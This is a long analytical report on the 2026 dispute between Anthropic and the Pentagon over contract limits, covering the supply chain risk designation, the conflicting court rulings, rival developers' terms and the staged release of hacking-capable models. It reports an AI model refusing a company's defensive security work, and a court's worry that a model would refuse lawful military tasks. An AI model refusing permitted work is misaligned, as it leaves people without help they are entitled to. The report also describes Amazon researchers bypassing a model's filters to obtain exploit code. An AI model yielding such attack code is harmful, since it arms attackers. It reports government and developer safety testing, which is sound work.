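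Michael overstated the law, though. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits them if they pass review, and the government can use purchased data to track Americans without a judge's approval. Even if the Pentagon had no plans to do what a ban was meant to stop, it could reasonably worry that Anthropic would read the ban too broadly. But the two sides could have dealt with that by defining their terms, as Amodei and Michael had been trying to do since December.

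### Announcement, determination and notice

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models for every lawful purpose, by which he meant at least removing the contract's limits.

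Michael was still on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted, according to an anonymous source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data bought from brokers about Americans, including their locations, web browsing and finances. If this single account is right, the two sides disagreed over a specific use as well as a principle, because the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of doing something that Amodei had described the day before as a reason for his red line.

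That evening, Anthropic said it would fight any designation in court, though it had not yet received a formal one. News reports date the designation anywhere from 27 February to 5 March because the Pentagon acted in several steps.

| Date, 2026 | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Announcement | Trump and Hegseth posted their orders on social media; neither cited a statute |
| 3 March | Determination | Hegseth made the formal finding, and signed letters under two statutes, Section 3252 and FASCSA |
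| 4 March | Notice | Anthropic received the two letters |
| 5 March | Public confirmation | The Pentagon said the designation was "effective immediately" |
| 19 March | Delivery of the determination | Anthropic received the written FASCSA determination |

The wording of the 5 March statement comes from Fortune (2026). The 3 March determination appears in a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) gave the later delivery date in its appeal brief.

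The steps also differed in scope. In his post, Hegseth barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", so a defence contractor could not have used Claude even for its customer service chatbot. The letters were much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation plainly applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which left the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected. Michael's written justification for the Pentagon is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth called his decision final.

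Talks continued after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then told the company "we are very close here", according to the California court. On 5 March, Amodei said the two sides had discussed both a handover to other suppliers and ways to keep working together with the safeguards in place. Michael wrote that evening that there was no active negotiation, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the two cases later produced conflicting rulings.

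### What OpenAI accepted

On the morning of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. That day, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

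The surveillance clause OpenAI first published was weak. It required the Pentagon to follow existing law when handling "private information" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about Americans. A lawyer could argue that location records anyone can buy are not private, and that monitoring under an internal procedure is not unconstrained.

On 2 March, OpenAI published additional wording that addressed much of this. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking with purchased data. The new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as banning only what the law already bans. But existing law seems to let agencies buy the data, so on that reading the sentence about purchased data would have almost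 no effect. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger gap, because an agency that collects Americans' messages while watching foreigners could call the collection incidental.

The published additions do not change the clause on weapons, which still bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive lets a commander exercise judgment without approving each attack, so the clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing, but the published wording gives the directive's date only in the sentence on testing, not in the one on human control.

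On 8 July, OpenAI published principles for all its national security and law enforcement work, including its existing work for the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeats the company's flat statement that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles themselves set a looser rule, which is close to the Pentagon's own approach. They rule out systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters", but they do not require a human decision on every action, provided that people make informed choices about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use.

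OpenAI's principles define mass domestic surveillance as including "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so an authorised programme with some limits might be acceptable. They add protections that the published contract lacks, such as a ban on using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. They also cover whether a human reviewer has the time and understanding to overrule the system. But they are company policy, and OpenAI expects to apply them differently as it handles more cases. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, but as of late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses it meant.

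### Google, xAI and other suppliers

xAI had moved first. In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, it became the second company, after Anthropic, to win approval for classified work, and it accepted use in any lawful scenario. There are no reports that it asked for red lines of its own. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, sources doubted that its model Grok could directly replace Claude.

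In late April, Google amended its existing contract to allow classified use. The Pentagon may use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The terms are known publicly mainly from a report by The Information. Reuters could not verify that report, but a source confirmed the lawful-use term to Axios.

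Tom's Hardware reports that, under Google's terms, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It is unclear whether that condition applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the terms would allow some domestic mass surveillance with human oversight. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and it cannot veto lawful government decisions about operations.

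Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight. Google has turned down some military work this year, leaving a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

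The Pentagon's announcement of 1 May also covered Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. The main evidence of the terms they accepted is the department's phrase "lawful operational use". A usage policy matters less for companies that only provide servers or chips, because the model's developer normally writes the rules for its use.

### Did OpenAI get the red lines that Anthropic was refused?

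OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions, and that its contract enforces them better.

| Supplier | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the terms it would not drop | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic could object, but it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude |
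| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | No deliberate tracking, even with purchased data | Barred only where law or policy requires human control | No outside judge in the published clauses; OpenAI can filter requests or end the contract |
| Google, as reported | Should not happen, perhaps with an exception for human oversight | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight | The Pentagon; Google has no veto |
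| xAI, as reported | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | The Pentagon |

On surveillance, OpenAI's claim is largely right. Its amended clause covers tracking individual Americans, whereas Anthropic's ban covers only mass surveillance. The clause also rules out the use of purchased data that, three days earlier, the Pentagon had reportedly asked Anthropic to allow. The Pentagon may have given way under criticism. It may also have found the clause easy to accept because the agreement does not cover its intelligence agencies, which are the most likely to want such data.

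The companies' terms on weapons would treat the same mission differently. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model on a distant server to direct 40 drones over a stretch of desert for two hours. A commander has chosen the area, the time and the kind of vehicle to attack, but nobody will approve individual strikes. The system has passed the Pentagon's review. Anthropic's ban would forbid this mission. OpenAI's contract probably would not, because the commander has already exercised the judgment that the directive requires. OpenAI's July principles might also allow it, after extra scrutiny. Google's terms would let the Pentagon decide whether the oversight was appropriate, and xAI's would allow the mission if it was lawful.

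OpenAI could still stop the drones with its filters, whereas Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its ban on classified networks. OpenAI may therefore enforce its weaker rule more effectively, if its filters work as it describes.

The wording also affects who wins an argument about a breach. Under Anthropic's terms, the two sides would argue about what the weapon does, while under OpenAI's they would argue about what Pentagon policy requires, and the Pentagon wrote that policy. OpenAI can end the contract if it thinks the Pentagon is wrong, but it might hesitate after what happened to Anthropic.

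### Replacing Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude. The military kept using Claude in the war. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

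The six months ended on 27 August, before the work was finished. Two weeks later, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He said all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

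Several sources contradicted Michael in a BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said that Claude was still embedded in Maven, and multiple people said that the Pentagon had used it as recently as the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Analysts fed data from Maven into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, among other tasks, and officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Some of the sources were former officials and contractors, who may not have known about the latest changes, but Michael had good reason to make the move sound easy.

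On 5 October, in response to questions from the BBC, the Pentagon said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was more than five weeks after the deadline and ten days after the appeals court ruling reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department gave MeriTalk the same statement, which appears in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Trump had met Amodei twice the week before and called him "great".

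Outsiders have little evidence of how well the replacements work. In February, the official who spoke to Axios admitted that other companies were behind Anthropic in specialised government uses. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

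One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil itself, which doesn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, so changing the model would not eliminate the difference in speed.

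## May a government penalise a developer that refuses its terms?

Nobody in the Anthropic dispute denies that a government can buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms. Anthropic's two lawsuits, both filed on 9 March 2026, are about whether the government may also label the supplier a security risk and keep it out of other companies' defence work. In August, a federal judge in California held that the Pentagon had broken the law by doing so. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel finding that Hegseth had made under a different statute on the same day as the first.

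### Two statutes and two courts

Congress wrote Section 3252 into the 2011 defence authorisation act because it feared that enemies could attack Pentagon systems through a global supply chain. Agencies across the government can use FASCSA, which passed in 2018. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but a few differences in wording turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
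|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Hegseth found the same two things, plus a significant risk and an urgent need to act |
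| Procedure | Consult officials, decide in writing, explain the decision to Congress | Notify the supplier and let it respond, though an urgent need can postpone this |
| Reach in this case | National security systems, including subcontractors' work on them | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

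*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review) contains the FASCSA wording and Hegseth's findings, and *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) contains the deadline.

Anthropic brought two cases because the two laws differ on where a designation can be challenged, as the last row shows. The law requires FASCSA challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. Congress set no such rule for Section 3252, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a trial court in San Francisco, where it also challenged the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media.

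### The California case

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the social media orders and the Section 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction, which stops a government action while the case continues. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can give when the important facts are not in dispute. The company won on free speech, due process and administrative law, but lost one claim about presidential power.

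The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the motive in the Pentagon's statements. In a memorandum, Undersecretary Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department.

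The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and had not mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

Lin's reasoning has a weakness. On 24 February Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses. He did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews, so the refusal must have been part of the reason for the designation. But the government weakened its own case by telling the court that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. If that is right, the refusal can't fully explain the designation.

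At the hearing, Lin also asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The due process claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Damage to reputation alone does not support such a claim, but Anthropic had also lost the right to be considered for federal work. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless there is a real emergency, officials must tell such a company what they plan, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing. Anthropic got none of this before the designation. Given the chance, it could have explained that it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has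 deployed the model.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside agency decisions that exceed the law, skip required steps or lack a reasoned basis. Lin found all three faults:

- The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.
- Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
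- Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
- Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of less intrusive measures.
- On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later his next declaration dealt only with the risk from updates.

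She also ruled against eight civil agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, that had cut Anthropic off on Trump's orders. Five others, including NASA, won because they had taken only interim steps.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin thought the company had barely argued it, making only passing references to four procurement statutes. The loss changed little, because she had already found the order retaliatory and barred the agencies from carrying it out.

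Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to use other developers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The Pentagon can also use the ordinary rules for suspending or debarring a contractor, which include notice and a chance to respond. The government objected that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin pointed to a rule against giving a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. That rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might cover some uses of Claude. The government's worry therefore had some substance, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum.

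In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon in the case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the practical uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't by itself justify calling the old one a potential saboteur, as Section 3252 requires.

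### The D.C. Circuit case

In the FASCSA case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the case. The three judges compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, without deciding who was right. According to MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

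Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. That estimate also covered the wider bans, which Lin's injunction had already blocked, so the losses still at stake may have been smaller.

The judges denied a stay that Anthropic wanted and put the case on a fast schedule. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order a "resounding victory" and, incorrectly, a "stay allowing the government to designate Anthropic", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

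At the argument on 19 May, two of the judges seemed more concerned with the product itself than with Anthropic's intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas said "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

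FASCSA covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product's design or operation, and Katsas's opinion depends on reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude's design. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would do so again and block something the military needed and believed the contract allowed. Katsas and Rao had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that whether the statute applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

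This makes some sense, because if a model refuses to help during an attack, the soldiers are in the same danger whether its maker is a foreign agent or an American company acting on conscience. But the definition now covers a very wide range of ordinary products. Suppose a company sells the army a drone that won't take off near a civilian airport, and declines to remove the block. The company has arranged how the drone operates, so it meets this part of the definition. It is then protected only by the other required findings, which are that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary, and that no milder measure is reasonably available. If a court defers heavily to the secretary on those findings, the company has little protection.

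The majority deferred to the government by asking only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable and, because national security was involved, resolving doubts about the law in the government's favour, as Steptoe explains. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority therefore relied on more modest evidence, namely Anthropic's control over training and future updates, and past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

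The evidence also included an allegation that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. This may refer to the executive's question that Michael also cited against Anthropic in California, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

Katsas and Rao also rejected the constitutional claims. They agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found no link between the speech and the exclusion. In their view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, and was entitled to do so. The panel had leaned this way in an April statement, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, that described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the determination. The majority also found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then letting it contest the decision.

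Henderson would have struck down the exclusion because she read FASCSA to require the same malicious intent as Section 3252. FASCSA's list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so a reader would expect "otherwise manipulate" to mean something equally hostile. The majority's best answer is that Congress chose "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018 when it could have copied "adversary" and "subvert" from the older law. Both readings are plausible, but Henderson's makes better sense of a law about supply chain security, because under the majority's reading a company can become a risk by deciding how its own product works.

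### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts disagree only partly about the statutes. Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, or with her finding that Anthropic had no such motive.

| Issue | California | D.C. Circuit | Can both stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, under Section 3252 | No, under FASCSA | Yes, because the wording differs |
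| Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Unlawful | Not part of the case | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | To punish public criticism | Because it refused a contract term | Not easily |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, as there was no emergency | No, a prompt one afterwards was enough | Not easily |
| Did the procedural faults matter? | Yes | No | Yes, although the reasoning clashes |

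The courts' conclusions on free speech are the hardest to reconcile. Lin found that the Section 3252 designation was itself retaliation, so it is hard to argue that Hegseth posted on X to punish Anthropic and then signed a narrower order to protect military systems. He signed that designation on the same day as the FASCSA one, over the same quarrel, and probably didn't have a different motive for each. The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted without the speech, whereas the majority never reached that question.

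Neither court has to follow the other. The Ninth Circuit could eventually have reviewed Lin's view of the case, but at both sides' request it paused the government's appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, a company that builds logistics software for the army and tax software for a civil agency can't safely use Claude in the army product. It can use Claude in its own payroll department and, if the agency agrees, in the tax software. The rules for its internal computers are less clear. Steptoe reports that the Pentagon has suggested keeping Claude off certain systems even when nobody is using it for a contract, which may go beyond what FASCSA allows. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

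### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its ruling, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law meant for hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. The company warned that, if the ruling stands, American firms risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

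Due process may be the developer's best argument before the full court. The majority excused the missing procedure on the ground that a hearing beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Yet five weeks before, in the Hesai case, the same court had refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The full court could enforce that rule without deciding what Hegseth's motives were or what "manipulate" means.

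A win on that ground might not help Anthropic much. In Hesai's case, the judges sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling the label. The Pentagon had already reconsidered Anthropic's exclusion once by early June and evidently kept it.

Before the September ruling, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, but they did not persuade the court's majority.

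On 20 October former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). They argued, among other things, that Anthropic's position helps the United States keep its lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. In November a Trump-aligned think tank opposed a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those statements support close scrutiny of every frontier developer, but they don't show that Anthropic is riskier than its competitors.

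The government argued in its 18 November opposition that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because the majority's definition could cover almost any supplier that limits what its software does.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision, and the exclusion remained in force.

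## Who gets the strongest models first?

Developers now give some of their strongest models to a small group before releasing them to the public. The US government is in that group, tests some of the models beforehand, and has growing influence over who else gets access. While Anthropic was fighting its exclusion from Pentagon work, other parts of the government were testing its newest models and deciding who could use them.

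### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model, or its riskiest abilities, to selected users before, or instead of, the public. Developers do this mainly with models that are good at hacking. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A criminal who finds one in a web browser can attack at once, but the browser's maker has to write a fix and wait for millions of people to install it. If the maker gets the model a few weeks before the public, it can fix some of the flaws first.

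Safeguards alone can't give defenders this advantage, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but the models refused and the company turned to an open Chinese model. A developer that vets its users can relax its safeguards only for defenders.

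### One model under two names

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026, with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding software flaws for wider release. Anthropic chooses the members of this programme, called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

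On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it, for defensive work.

When Fable 5's filters detect a cyber request that could be dangerous, they block it, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that it considered harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. A programmer with an ordinary bug may therefore get help from the older model while a Glasswing partner gets help from the new one, so trying Fable 5 would not show the programmer what the partner can do.

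### Astra

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra under one name but varies the safeguards. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cyber ability, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

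OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The ordinary version reviews code for weaknesses and patches them but refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI gave a small group of "alpha testers" access to those functions and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for cyber defenders. It had already offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August.

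### Which agencies are among the first users?

An OpenAI spokesperson said Astra's alpha testers included the US government, but the company declined to name the organisations. It described the group as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. That could mean the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, but it could also mean the NSA, which defends military systems and breaks into foreign ones.

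Slightly more is public about the terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. In April OpenAI demonstrated it to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government, including national security agencies. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). Such vetting can establish that an applicant works for the NSA, but not what the agency will use the model for. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in credits to Daybreak participants, partly to help government agencies, according to SiliconANGLE.

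Anthropic's position is odder because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was still working with Anthropic in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), though that doesn't establish that the agency was using Mythos. On 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted. The ban kept the department from using a line of models that was available to Apple and Cisco.

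President Trump wants many more officials to have the strongest models. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, he told CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cyber tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". Three days later, in NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI and national security, he told agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

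### What testers may do before release

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing before release. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

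Some tests check whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its filters. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

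Testers may also switch filters off, as CAISI and the British institute did in July when they compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with leading American closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 41 flaws in V8, the best closed models ran code of their choice about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. With the filters on, the American scores would have reflected the models' refusals as well as their skill.

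Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the NSA a central part in testing. It calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangements.

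The government's lead over the public could be much longer than 30 days, because trusted partners may have the model for some time before its general release. The public got its first Mythos-class model about two months after Anthropic's first partners did. If the government had gotten access a month before those partners, it would have been about three months ahead of the public.

Developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define "covered" too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

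### When does a test become an operation?

When testers check whether a model can break into a browser, a successful test can produce a working attack that an operator could use on somebody's browser. OpenAI says it is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. If the NSA had run the same test, it would have had two new flaws to use against foreign targets and a reason to keep them secret.

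The order covers this only briefly. Government access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". A developer could cite the word "use" to insist that the government only test the model, but the order doesn't require that limit. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, to find flaws and coordinate patches, but it doesn't require the NSA to hand over every flaw it discovers while testing a model. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that suspected misuse would have to rely on its own agreement with the agency.

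| Who has access | Purpose | What stands between testing and operations |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Measuring abilities and attacking safeguards | Neither runs spying or military operations |
| The NSA under Executive Order 14409 | Measuring cyber abilities | "Use" requirements that the order leaves to officials and developers |
| US government alpha testers of Astra | Protecting critical infrastructure | Little, because they are meant to use the model in their work |

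OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon may add a limit, because it does not cover the NSA, and permission to test a model doesn't obviously let the agency use it for its own work. How the agency reaches the model probably matters more. A developer can close an account on its own servers after 30 days, but a copy on a classified network will keep running until the government removes it. The order refers only to "access", which could mean either arrangement. Anthropic has promised that its technical staff will work alongside government evaluators, and they might notice if the agency used the model for something other than testing. But the NSA's benchmarks are classified, so the agency could keep those staff out of the most sensitive work.

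### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners and can apply even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone.

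The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker, publicly available models could find the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others can easily check its claim. The government's case is harder to judge because, by Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

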